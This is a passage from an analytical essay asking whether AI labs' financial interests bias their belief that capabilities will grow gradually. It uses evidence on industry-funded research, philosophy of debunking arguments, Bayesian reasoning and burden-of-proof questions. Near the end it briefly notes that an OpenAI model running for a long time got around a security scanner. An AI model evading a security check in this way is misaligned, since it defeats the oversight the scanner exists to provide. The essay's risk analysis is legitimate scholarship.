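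Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the company's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of independent studies found that a product worked, about 76% of sponsored ones would too, at the first ratio. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first result as moderate in quality and for the second as low. They had only four papers comparing findings about harm, too few to say whether sponsorship affected those findings.

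The sponsored studies didn't look worse by the usual standards. They assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about as well as the independent studies did, and they more often reported satisfactory blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. Cochrane concludes that standard checks don't detect the industry bias. For example, a company might test its drug against too low a dose of a rival drug in an otherwise well-run trial, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The sponsored papers' conclusions also matched their own results less often, so some of the distortion seems to enter at the writing stage.

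A lab could similarly run every benchmark correctly and still choose measures that make progress look smooth. A reader who checked only whether the tests were run competently would miss the problem. Shah and colleagues partly guard against it in Google DeepMind's paper by discussing jumps on single tasks as well as broad averages.

Bias may not explain all of the 1.27 ratio. Companies choose which drugs to sponsor, and a sensible company chooses drugs that already look promising. Similarly, some investors and researchers may have gone to the AI labs because they had seen good evidence that scaling works.

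More recent figures show that the gap can depend on how much of the money comes from companies. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 influential trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. But the comparison included no independently funded trials, and trials may become widely cited partly because the treatment worked.

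### Reviews of passive smoking

The strongest association comes from tobacco. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking damages health. All the reviewers could draw on the same published research, but 94% of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that it wasn't harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews.

*Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero's chapter for the European Environment Agency, reprints the statistical analysis. After adjusting for the reviews' quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero estimated an odds ratio of 88.4 for industry ties (95% interval 16.4 to 476.5). Bero writes that reviews finding no harm were about 90 times more likely to have industry funding than reviews finding harm, but 88.4 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. It also doesn't mean that industry ties made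 a finding of no harm 90 times as common. If the share of reviews reaching a conclusion rises from 13% to 94%, the odds rise from about 0.15 to 1 to about 16 to 1. That is roughly a hundredfold increase in the odds, but the conclusion is only about seven times as common.

A factor of seven is still huge, and industry ties were the only factor clearly associated with the conclusion. There was no sign that the quality of a review mattered, but the interval for quality ran from below 0.1 to 67.5, so the analysis could hardly have detected an effect.

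This doesn't show that tobacco money changed the minds of the scientists who took it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 scientists sincerely doubt that passive smoking is dangerous, and a tobacco company pays 15 of the doubters to write reviews. All 15 funded reviewers would then find no harm, compared with 5 of the other 85 scientists (6%). The odds ratio would be infinite even though the money changed nobody's mind.

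Internal documents released through lawsuits show that the tobacco industry chose its scientists. Lawyers selected many of the research projects, and notes from a 1988 industry meeting record a proposal to recruit teams of scientists around the world "to keep the controversy alive". Companies also withheld results. A German laboratory owned by Philip Morris found that the smoke coming off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but did not publish the finding.

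After a 1981 Japanese study linked passive smoking with lung cancer, tobacco companies paid for a rival study to discredit it. Japanese researchers did the work, but an industry law firm secretly managed the project, and an industry consultant eventually published the results under his name alone. One of the Japanese researchers, who had kept the original data, later reported that the published analysis left out data that didn't support its argument, and that including the full data changed the conclusion.

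The 94% figure therefore combines sincere bias, selection and deliberate deception, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. This matters for MIRI's comparison of OpenAI with the tobacco industry, because the labs' researchers openly publish under their employers' names and nobody has produced documents showing that a lab hid evidence of sudden jumps to protect its safety argument. Selection is a better parallel, since it requires no bribery or deceit.

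### Mortgage managers and Exxon

To judge whether people believe a claim they profit from, it helps to look at what they do when acting on their real beliefs would make them money. The American housing crash gave economists an unusual chance to do this. Banks had made a lot of money from securitization, which means bundling mortgages together and selling shares in the bundle to investors. After the crash, many people assumed that the bankers had known house prices were about to collapse and had kept selling anyway.

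Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at the bankers' own homes. They took the names of midlevel managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and used public records to trace the homes the managers bought and sold. They compared the managers with lawyers who didn't specialize in property and with stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and probably also received large bonuses during the boom.

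Managers who saw the crash coming could have sold their homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying. On average, the managers instead bought second homes and moved into more expensive houses. Their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the lawyers and analysts, and managers on the selling side of the business did particularly badly.

This is good evidence that most of the managers weren't knowingly selling a disaster. But their jobs could still have shaped their beliefs. Cheng and colleagues point out that bad incentives and distorted beliefs can reinforce each other, and people whose living depended on selling mortgage products seem to have been among the most optimistic, which hints at such an effect. They also acknowledge that the managers weren't subprime borrowers, so their purchases don't show what they thought of the riskiest loans, and that some might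 have protected themselves by betting against housing stocks. It's even possible that nobody could have identified the bubble, however well they reasoned from the information available.

Exxon looks like the opposite case. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared the projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. They judged 63% to 83% of the projections accurate, about as good as those of independent scientists. The average projection was a rise of 0.20°C per decade. Meanwhile, the company publicly stressed the uncertainty of climate science and cast doubt on the models.

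Exxon had good forecasts and told the public something less alarming, which suggests that its public statements were strategic rather than sincere. But the scientists who made the forecasts mostly weren't the executives who gave the speeches, and an executive might have sincerely talked himself out of believing his own staff. The episode also shows that a financial interest doesn't always spoil research, since Exxon paid these scientists and their forecasts were about right.

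The housing test would be hard to run on lab employees. A banker who expected a crash had a clear reason to sell his house, but an AI researcher who privately expected a sudden leap in capabilities might keep her shares in the lab because the leap could make them far more valuable, and one who expected steady progress might keep them too. The Exxon test would work better because a lab's internal forecasts could show that its staff expected jumps while it publicly promised gradual progress. The best-known documents from *Musk v. OpenAI* don't show this.

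### Funding and conclusions in AI research

Research on the influence of money in AI has mostly examined who receives it. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared big technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked at computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. This shows how common the ties are, but not whether they affect researchers' conclusions.

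No one seems to have published an AI equivalent of the passive smoking study, which checked whether authors' financial ties predicted their papers' conclusions. Researchers could fairly easily do this by collecting articles on whether AI capabilities will jump, removing the names, and asking readers to classify each article's position before revealing who had paid the authors.

Health researchers have done a similar analysis of articles on tobacco harm reduction, the idea that smokers who won't quit should switch to less dangerous products such as e-cigarettes. They found 49% of articles in favour and 42% against. Articles with support from the e-cigarette industry had about 21 times the odds of being in favour, though the estimate was very imprecise. This dispute is closer to the one about AI than passive smoking is, because informed people still disagree about it. A similar study of AI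 could show that financial ties and conclusions go together, but not whether the people with ties or those without them were wrong.

Choosing the comparison group would also be awkward, because AI labs can give or withhold access as well as money. Outside researchers often need a lab's permission to study its best models or internal data, as METR did when it assessed Anthropic. A researcher with no lab funding might still worry about losing access, so counting her as independent could hide part of the effect.

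### Applying this to the labs

All the older studies had something that let researchers recognize bias, and for the continuity premise the equivalent is mostly missing.

| Case | What made a test possible | Nearest equivalent for the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit experiments (Babcock and Loewenstein) | Random sides and a known award | None, since nobody assigns people to labs at random |
| Drug trials (Cochrane) | Thousands of trials, many without a company sponsor | Forecasts by lab staff and outsiders who see the same data |
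| Passive smoking (Bero) | Authors with and without ties, and strong evidence of harm | Articles on sudden jumps, sorted by their authors' ties |
| Mortgage managers (Cheng and colleagues) | Personal purchases and a later crash | Private bets on what the next model will be able to do |
| Exxon | Internal forecasts and later temperatures | Internal capability forecasts and later test results |

Most of the equivalent evidence about AI labs could be collected, but it is harder to check whether their assumption of gradual progress is correct. Beliefs about climate and housing could be checked once temperatures rose and house prices fell, whereas a smooth decade of AI progress wouldn't prove that the next model will be a small step. A model that jumped far beyond its predecessor with no comparable increase in inputs would be strong evidence against the assumption, but that jump might itself be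 the dangerous event.

These studies are a good reason to check the labs' reasoning closely, but they can't measure how biased it is. Favourable results were about 1.27 times as common with sponsorship in medicine, while favourable conclusions were about seven times as common with tobacco ties, and we don't know which figure, if either, fits AI. The labs' case for continuity resembles the tobacco reviews in that it interprets a scattered literature, which leaves a lot to judgment. But it is much more like an ordinary drug trial in how open it is about who wrote it and who paid.

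The remedies for bias in these studies may apply to AI labs better than the numbers do. In the experiments Kunda describes, telling people to be objective did little to stop them from judging unwelcome research more harshly. The bias disappeared when experimenters asked them how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. In the lawsuit experiments, asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

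A lab could easily run two checks. Before using a smooth benchmark curve to support its plan, it could ask whether it would have accepted the same benchmark as evidence of a jump. It could also give the same unpublished results to two groups of researchers, and ask one to argue that the next model will be a modest step and the other to argue that it won't. If both groups wrote equally convincing reports, the lab would know that its confidence had depended partly on which question it asked.

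## Whether a motive bears on the truth of the premise

Whether AI capabilities will jump depends on how neural networks respond to more compute, data and research, not on why a lab expects gradual progress. If a leaked email proved that OpenAI's leaders had adopted the continuity premise because it let them keep releasing models, the critics would be right about the company, but the next model would be no more or less capable. A motive can still affect how much outsiders should trust what a lab tells them, and how much proof the lab itself asks for before it goes ahead.

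### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but chemists later confirmed that benzene does have a ring.

In a 1941 essay, the writer C. S. Lewis complained that people had turned this mistake into a way of arguing. They assumed that an opponent was wrong, then explained how he came to be so silly. Lewis called this Bulverism, after Ezekiel Bulver, a character he invented. At five, Ezekiel hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and Ezekiel concludes that he'll never need to refute anyone.

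C. S. Lewis gives the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking should check the sum, because the man's wishes might explain an error, but only the arithmetic can show whether there is one. If the sum is right, his wishes don't matter. Lewis also warned that both sides of a dispute can use Bulverism, which means assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining why they hold the view. A lab could answer its critics by pointing to the critics' own interests, and neither side would then be discussing AI.

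The MIRI author mostly avoids this mistake. The author suggests a motive for OpenAI's change of view but doesn't conclude from it that progress will come in jumps, and even calls it reasonable to expect, as OpenAI does, that AI will start to transform the world within a few years.

A bad argument for the premise also does not show that the premise is false. Progress could turn out to be gradual even if every reason OpenAI gives for expecting it fails.

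C. S. Lewis's advice to check the sum before discussing the motive works for a bank balance because anyone with the ledger can do the sum. But if a man wants a loan and won't show the bank his ledger, the manager has to decide how far to trust him, and would be foolish to ignore how much he wants the money. Outsiders are often in the manager's position with AI labs, which don't publish the compute figures needed to test the premise properly.

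### When an origin should worry someone

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with a harmless case. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory explains his belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, a lab researcher might expect gradual progress because she has spent years watching scores rise smoothly. It would be more worrying if she expected it only because she had taken a job at a lab.

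Debunking arguments use a belief's origin to undermine it. The best-known ones are about morality. Perhaps people feel obliged to feed their children because ancestors who felt this way left more descendants. That explanation works whether or not the obligation is real, so if evolution led people to the moral truth, it seems to have done so by coincidence. Similarly, a critic can argue that commercial pressure would lead labs to expect gradual progress whether or not progress will be gradual.

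Even a successful debunking argument only removes support for a belief. In an example associated with the philosopher John Pollock, you see a wall that looks red, then learn that a red light is shining on it. You no longer have a good reason to think the wall is red, but you haven't learned that it isn't red.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when learning how a belief originated should make someone less confident in it. She discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about language, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. He suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which disturbed him.

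Upbringing and schooling affect nearly everything people think, so we can't give up every belief that has a history like this, but we can't ignore all such histories either. Vavova imagines someone who takes part in an experiment, reads some data on pet therapy, finds them overwhelmingly convincing, and buys her grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters email to say that they used subliminal images to prime half the participants to read the data a particular way. She can't dismiss the email by insisting that the data really were convincing, because they would have seemed so to her if she had been primed. The experimenter, like anyone, could also have been primed, but has no evidence of it and needn't worry.

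Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule that would require people to prove their own reliability before believing anything, since nobody could do that for all their beliefs at once.

White thinks the origin of a belief is worrying only when it points to something else, such as disagreement. On his view, Cohen should be bothered because intelligent people at Harvard think he's wrong. Vavova replies that a dictator could brainwash everyone into the same belief, and finding this out would be alarming even though nobody disagreed. She seems to be right, and her point matters for AI because the labs share many incentives. If those incentives affect their judgment, agreement between the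 labs is not very reassuring.

Her rule gives a lab researcher some reason to doubt herself. Babcock and Loewenstein's lawsuit experiments showed that people interpret evidence in favour of whichever side they are assigned, and this result doesn't depend on any view about AI. Suppose the researcher is 90% confident in the continuity premise, thinks there's an even chance that her job has biased her, and guesses that she would be 60% confident without the bias. Averaging 90% and 60% gives 75%.

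A lab researcher may also have independent reasons to trust her own judgment. Vavova says Cohen could have kept his view if he'd had reason to think that Harvard's students were more swayed by their professors than Oxford's were. Similarly, the researcher can point out that she sees unreleased models that academics don't. This is an advantage, but it doesn't cancel the effect of owning shares in the company.

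Evidence of bias is often too weak to settle how much to revise a belief, or whether to revise it at all. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* discusses "gray cases", where learning about a belief's origin causes worry and can be a reason to investigate, but doesn't justify giving the belief up. The labs' assumption of gradual progress is a good example, because critics have shown that a commercial motive is plausible without proving that it produced the belief. That is a good reason to ask the labs for more of their data, but it does little to support the conclusion that progress will be sudden.

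### How much a lab's word is worth

Suppose a listener starts out 70% confident in the continuity premise, and then a lab says that it's true. How much this should move her depends on how likely the lab was to say so in either case. If the lab would affirm the premise with probability 0.98 if it were true and 0.90 if it were false, her new probability is

(0.7 × 0.98) / (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.90) ≈ 0.72.

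She has learned almost nothing, because the lab would probably have said the same thing whether or not the premise was true. Now suppose the premise is affirmed instead by an independent reviewer, who would affirm it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The same calculation raises her probability to about 0.90, even though the reviewer is less likely than the lab to affirm a true premise.

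| Speaker | Affirms if true | Affirms if false | Listener's confidence if the speaker affirms | Listener's confidence if the speaker denies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with an interest | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Independent reviewer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Lab that would speak the same way regardless | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last row shows the largest effect that proving a motive can normally have. If the lab would be equally likely to affirm the premise whether or not it was true, its statement is no evidence either way, and the listener should return to her initial 70%. A listener who had trusted the lab as much as the reviewer would have to drop from 90% to 70%. The drop only removes the confidence she had gained from misplaced trust, though it might feel like evidence against the premise.

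The lab's statement should lower her confidence below 70% only if the lab is more likely to affirm the premise when it is false than when it is true. This could happen if the lab talked most about gradual progress when its results alarmed it. But even if the lab affirmed the premise with probability 0.98 when it was false and 0.90 when it was true, her confidence should only drop to about 68%.

Agreement between labs doesn't add much either, because they don't reach their views independently. Even if they did, it would take about 16 of them to match the reviewer.

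A lab's denial would be more informative. In the example, it should lower the listener's confidence to 32%, further than the reviewer's denial would, because the lab had a strong reason to say the opposite. Pachocki's warning of an avalanche of fundamental advances is close to a denial, so it probably deserves more weight than OpenAI's earlier reassurances. It probably deserves less weight than the example suggests, though, because such warnings can also attract investors.

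These calculations apply when readers rely on someone's word, but a good argument can be judged without it. Shah and colleagues cite a study that predicted benchmark scores, which readers can look up, and its errors are the same size whoever cites it. Their argument that an unexpected advance in one of many research streams makes little difference to the total would be equally strong or weak if MIRI had made it.

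### When the lab chooses what to publish

Checking the evidence helps less when an interested party has chosen which evidence to show. For example, a lab might track ten skills. If progress is gradual, eight rise smoothly and two jump, and if it isn't, four rise smoothly and six jump. In either case, the lab could publish three accurate, smooth curves, and checking them would not show whether progress is gradual.

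A reader who thinks the lab picked the three skills at random should raise her confidence that progress is gradual from 70% to about 97%, because the chance of getting three smooth curves that way is about 47% if progress is gradual and 3% if it isn't. But a lab that wanted to look predictable could have found three smooth curves in either case, so a reader who knows this should stay at 70%. The lab's motive therefore makes a difference of 27 percentage points, even though every number it published was true.

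*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models a decision-maker who receives verifiable information from parties with a stake in her decision. If she thinks strategically and knows which facts are relevant and what the parties want, she may be able to learn everything from just one of them.

Suppose a regulator wants to know how far off a lab was when it forecast its latest model's score. The error is equally likely to be 5, 10, 20 or 40 points, and the lab can keep the figure secret but can't fake it. If the regulator took silence to mean the average error, about 19 points, a lab with an error of 5 or 10 would do better to publish. Silence would then imply an error of 20 or 40, averaging 30, so a lab with an error of 20 would publish too. A regulator who thinks this through will treat silence as an error of 40, so the lab can't gain by hiding its error.

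Outsiders can't reason this way about AI labs, because they usually don't know which measurements a lab has made. Labs also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as not wanting to help a competitor. Suppose a lab would withhold its compute figures 80% of the time if the premise were true and 95% of the time if it were false. If the lab withholds them, an outsider who was 70% confident in the premise should still be about 66% confident.

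Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties generally isn't enough to bring out the facts if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to reveal what the others hide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete fiercely for customers, but none of them gains much by publishing evidence that iterative deployment is unsafe. MIRI would be glad to publish such evidence but doesn't have the data. Outside evaluators such as METR could fill the gap, provided the lab they are evaluating doesn't decide what they can publish.

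### How much evidence is enough

A financial interest can also affect what a lab does without changing what anyone there believes. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We'd want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

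Suppose that going ahead with the next model gains B if the continuity premise is true and loses L if it's false. A false premise might not always lead to disaster, so L is an average. If disaster would follow one time in ten, L is a tenth of what the disaster would cost. When the premise has probability p, going ahead is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only if

p > L / (L + B).

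If L equals B, the lab should go ahead when it is more than 50% confident. If L is 19 times B, it needs more than 95%.

Suppose a lab is 80% confident that the premise is true. The company gains 1 unit if it is true and loses 1 if it isn't, so it needs only 50% confidence and goes ahead. But other people stand to gain 3 units or lose 75. Counting everyone, the possible gain is 4 units and the possible loss is 76, so the lab needs 95% confidence and should wait. The problem is that the lab counts only its own gains and losses. Nobody has lied or misread the evidence, so neither leaked emails nor a survey of employees' beliefs would reveal it.

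This account fits harms that a lab's mistakes cause mostly to outsiders, like the attack on Hugging Face, better than it fits human extinction. If AI killed everyone, the people who run the labs would die too, so even a selfish executive has a strong reason to avoid that.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. A lab could likewise publish its 80% and leave a regulator to set the standard, which would be much better than saying only that it expects continuous progress.

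But values can influence the 80% too. In 2000 Heather Douglas pointed out that scientists have to make judgment calls long before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, a study of the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. A pathologist who is more worried about missing a poison might count more borderline cases as cancer. AI researchers face similar choices. If a model's score on a test rises from 30% to 70% in one generation, someone has to decide whether to call that a jump, and Google DeepMind's plan doesn't set precise limits that would settle the question.

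### Who should have to prove what

The MIRI author thinks that if a company admits its technology could cause human extinction, and might not be able to control it, the company should have to show that it won't cause extinction. The author mainly worries about OpenAI's hope that AI will help solve the alignment problem. An AI capable enough to solve it might also be capable enough to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows which ability would come first, or whether there is any real gap between them.

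This argument doesn't depend on why OpenAI assumes gradual progress. A lab with purely altruistic motives would need the same amount of evidence, because its mistakes would kill just as many people.

Read literally, though, the demand is impossible to meet, since no evidence can make anyone certain that a new technology is safe. The formula offers a more practical version, in which the required confidence rises with the possible loss, reaching 99.9% if L is 999 times B. But counting all the future generations that extinction would prevent could make L so large that no lab could ever go ahead, so the demand needs a specific confidence level. That level could also depend on what the lab wants to do. Testing a model on a few closely monitored computers usually puts fewer people at risk than selling it to millions, so testing could reasonably require less proof.

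Another argument for putting the burden of proof on the labs is that they have the data. A lab benefits from hiding alarming results if outsiders have to prove that its model is dangerous, but not if the lab has to prove that the model is safe. Drug companies, for example, have to run trials and submit the results before they can sell a new drug. A lab with real trade secrets could show its data to a regulator in private.

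Defenders of the labs reply that delay does harm too. A slow drug regulator can keep good medicines from people who die waiting for them. The formula already includes this loss, since B is the benefit of going ahead. But a short delay only postpones most of that benefit. Suppose that a model would bring 100 units of benefit if the premise is true and 100 of harm if it's false. Someone choosing between building it now and never building it should build if she's more than 50% confident that the premise is true. But if waiting a year would reduce the benefit by only 3 units and would reveal for certain whether the premise was true, she should build now only if she's more than 97% confident.

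If she learned nothing during the year, she would face the same choice again with slightly less to gain. So her choice depends heavily on how much people can learn without building the next model. OpenAI says it learns from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The MIRI author thinks it's absurd to say science has to work this way, because we can use theories to make predictions and we already have relevant evidence. For example, many large animals died out around the time humans reached their part of the world, which suggests that more intelligent creatures can be very dangerous to less intelligent ones.

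OpenAI is right that theory alone would probably not have predicted exactly how its long-running model would get around a security scanner. But researchers could learn a lot about such problems by spending a year studying the models they already have. The case for waiting is therefore stronger than it would be if the only alternative to building new models were theorizing.

Delay could also be dangerous if a less careful rival goes ahead. Suppose L is 19 times B, but a rival would cause the same disaster nine times out of ten even if this lab stopped. Stopping would then prevent only a tenth of the expected loss, or 1.9 times B, and the confidence the lab needs seems to fall from 95% to about 66%.

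But a rival that would have caused most of the harm would presumably have supplied most of the benefits too. If the lab reduces both by nine-tenths, the figure goes back to 95%. It stays at 66% only if the lab treats the disaster as nearly inevitable but credits itself with all the benefits. That makes sense for the company's profits, which it would lose by stopping, but not for the benefits to the public, most of which the rival would provide anyway. A lab has a better argument if it is much safer than its competitors.
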